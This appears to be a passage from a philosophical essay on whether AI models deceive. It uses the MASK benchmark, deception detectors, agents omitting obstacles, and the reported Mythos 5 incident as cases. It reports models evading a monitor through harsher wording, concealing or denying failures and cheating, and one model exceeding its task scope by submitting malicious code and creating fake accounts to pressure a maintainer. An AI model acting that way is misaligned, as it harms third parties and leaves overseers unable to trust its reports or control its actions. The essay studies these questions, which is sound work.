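As a check, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers, tried to release it from its persona and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases, so the model can often identify which of its statements it would reject elsewhere. But this doesn't show that it meant to deceive, because an actor outside the theatre will also admit that he isn't Hamlet, and he never meant to deceive the audience.

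### The shortage of trustworthy examples

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss deception detectors, methods meant to reveal strategic deception even when the model's behaviour shows no sign of it. Many of these methods are probes on a model's activations. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples, because each label depends on a claim about what the model believes and wants.

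Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door, then goes out to play, may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would stop if she thought he had seen her cards. The dog and the poker player can look equally cunning on any one occasion, so we have to see what each does when the other party becomes suspicious. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Its training favoured some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or just acquired a habit of harsher wording.

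Role-play is another difficulty, and the researchers criticise MASK directly on this point. In one MASK example, the model plays a US Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. The researchers asked various models whether such instructions were likely in real use, and the larger and newer ones mostly called them implausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed that an AI researcher would write them.

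A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this, whereas one request to stop role-playing was almost always enough with the personas in MASK. They suspect that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said this, or when it said otherwise in other contexts. MASK's method assumes that the pressure prompt doesn't change the belief a model reveals under neutral questioning. Ren and colleagues tried to protect this assumption by leaving out prompts that offered new evidence, which helps with facts about poverty but less with scenarios that supply their own facts.

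Christopher Summerfield and colleagues gave a related warning in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals of their own, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied on anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing for, and that those who study scheming should avoid repeating this. An interpreter who is too eager to find reasons is especially prone to such mistakes, since she can find a plan behind almost any convenient falsehood.

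### What defenders of the charge can reply

One reply is to ignore intentions and look only for statements that a model believes to be false. Every strategic lie is such a statement, so a good falsehood detector would catch them all, along with many statements that aren't strategic lies. Smith and colleagues think this may be promising, but it doesn't avoid the problem of belief, because we would still have to know whether Gemini believed that it was Gemini.

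Researchers can also use a model's written reasoning to label its behaviour as deceptive. If the model writes that it will tell the user the tests passed so that he won't look further, its intent to deceive needs little interpretation. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for present purposes, but they worry that any case where the model doesn't write about deceiving will be labelled "honest". A detector that only spots talk of deceiving would then appear to be perfect.

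The role-play objection also applies only when the model takes its audience to know that it is pretending. A novelist's readers know that they are reading fiction, but a customer who asks a company's chatbot about hidden fees doesn't expect a made-up answer. Gemini's stage directions suggest that it took the President to know that it was pretending. A short, businesslike falsehood told to the customer would give us no such reason to excuse the model.

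The comparison with apes is a better argument for careful experiments than for avoiding talk of intentions. Engineers can return a language model to an earlier point in a conversation, change one detail and run it again as many times as they like, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee that has made a striking sign. Smith and colleagues, who adopt Dennett's view of belief, recommend such experiments. They also think the best evidence of deceptive intent comes from catching someone in acts that contradict what they say, which is a reason to study agents as well as chatbots.

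### A missing file

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

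To see what that title claims, suppose Dora asks an agent to add up a charity's donations for the year from twelve monthly files. The file for April isn't there. The agent gives her a total for the year and doesn't mention April. It has made no statement about April that could be a lie, but it may have concealed something. Several other things may have happened instead:

- It never registered the gap, perhaps because its program skipped over the missing file and carried on.
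- It registered the gap, but by the time it wrote the summary, forty steps later, nothing in its processing reflected this.
- It knew, and left April out because it took a good summary to be short.
- It was producing the sort of message that usually ends a task, or assumed that it was in a test with no real Dora.
- It had no settled view, and would say that the total was complete or incomplete depending on how she asked.

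The agent concealed the missing April file only if it knew the file was missing and left this out of the summary *so that* Dora would not find out. Evidence that it knew is needed first. It might have written in its notes that the file was missing, or estimated April's figures from March and May, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought it had the April figures. A truth probe could help show whether it still represented the file as missing while it wrote the summary.

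Evidence of an aim to conceal is harder to get, because an agent that thought April unimportant would know just as much. As the examples of the dog and the poker player suggest, researchers could run the task a hundred times with a user who will check the files and a hundred times with one who can't. If the agent omits April in 30 runs of the first set and 31 of the second, its silence doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone could find out. If it omits April in 3 runs of the first set and 31 of the second, its silence does depend on the chance of discovery, and concealment explains that much better than brevity does. The case for concealment would also be stronger if the agent reported trivial obstacles but not those that made its work look unfinished, or if it made up a figure for April.

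A denial would be stronger evidence of deception than silence, because silence may be mere neglect, while someone who denies what she did has been asked about it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. But a model can be sincerely wrong about its own conduct, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was about how it adds.

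The effect of the instructions in Codex is some evidence against concealment. If an agent reports obstacles once it is told to, then many of its omissions probably came from a poor sense of what users want to know. But this isn't decisive, because people who hide their mistakes also do so less once their employer explicitly forbids it. The omissions that remained despite the instructions would be more revealing, particularly if they were the embarrassing ones.

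### When conduct and stated judgement diverge

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered a more serious case in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

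In an August report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, AISI was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad arguments for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

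One village by the lake would say that Mythos 5 believed what it acted on, and the other would say that it believed what it said when asked. Neither standard helps much here, because a person can attack a target she knows is real, and the attack alone doesn't show whether she thinks it is real. Smith and colleagues would add that the model may have believed one thing during the task and another when questioned.

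In AISI's experiments, the model attacked no less often when the scenario stated that the target was a real person with no part in the test. If it had attacked *because* it believed its targets were simulated, this statement should have reduced the attacks, unless the model didn't believe it. So the belief that the targets were simulated probably wasn't its reason for attacking, even when it wrote that belief down. The model's conduct doesn't show that it made no judgement, because it may have acted against its own judgement, like Davidson's weak-willed smoker. It may have recognised that real people would suffer but given this too little weight.

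Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In August, AISI had used the more cautious phrase "potentially deceptive behaviours", as Cyber Daily reports. The fake accounts support Anthropic's stronger wording. They could serve the model's purpose only if the maintainer mistook one agent for several people, so it is hard to explain why the model created them without attributing an intention to mislead. The best alternative explanation is that the model thought it was in an exercise, like a trainee spy who gives her instructor a false name. She deceives nobody, because the instructor knows what she is doing. This explanation is weaker for a model that carried on after being told that the person was real, but it is not refuted, since a model that suspects everything of being a test may suspect that message too.

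### Describing and blaming

In August, a headline over a *Scientific American* article by Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, included the phrase "a heap of deception". After OpenAI's announcement in November, Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeated a news site's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to "hide" coding failures. Hiding a failure, unlike simply not mentioning it, requires knowing about it and aiming to conceal it. A rate of omissions doesn't establish either, and most readers will also take "hide" as a reproach.

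To say that someone deceives is to describe what they know and what they are trying to do, and it need not be a reproach. A striker who feints to the left deceives the goalkeeper, and friends who plan a surprise party deceive the guest of honour, but nobody has done anything wrong in either case. So "it deceived us" can mean only that a system meant us to believe something false and succeeded. Whether the system also wronged us depends on further matters, such as what it owed us and whether it can owe anyone anything.

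"Dishonest" is harder to divide. Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "brave" thick because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. McDowell has questioned whether anyone can always separate the description from the evaluation. On his view, someone who doesn't understand why people object to cruelty might be unable to tell which new acts count as cruel. The same may hold for dishonesty, since we apply the word to the landlord but not to the striker, and the difference seems to be what Ines could fairly expect. In its description of Mythos 5, Anthropic is therefore saying more than that the model meant to mislead.

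Anyone who wants to describe what the agent did without blaming anyone can use plainer terms. Chalmers observes that people already speak of AI systems' "models" and "goals", which carry fewer associations than "beliefs" and "desires". We could say that the agent's model of the task represented April as missing, and that the agent left April out of the summary because this served a goal of making Dora think the work was complete. But this requires just as much evidence as "the agent concealed it from her", and the same kind of interpretation, because we must still work out which goal the omission served. Although the description doesn't depend on the moral norm against deceit, for an interpretivist like Davidson it still depends on the norms by which we make sense of what an agent does.

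Some of the facts AISI disclosed about its test affect only who is to blame. Cyber Daily reports that the tasks mistakenly had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, and that the testers had not thought it necessary to forbid manipulating people. An employee in that position could reasonably say that her employer shared the responsibility, but she would still have opened the fake accounts in order to mislead.
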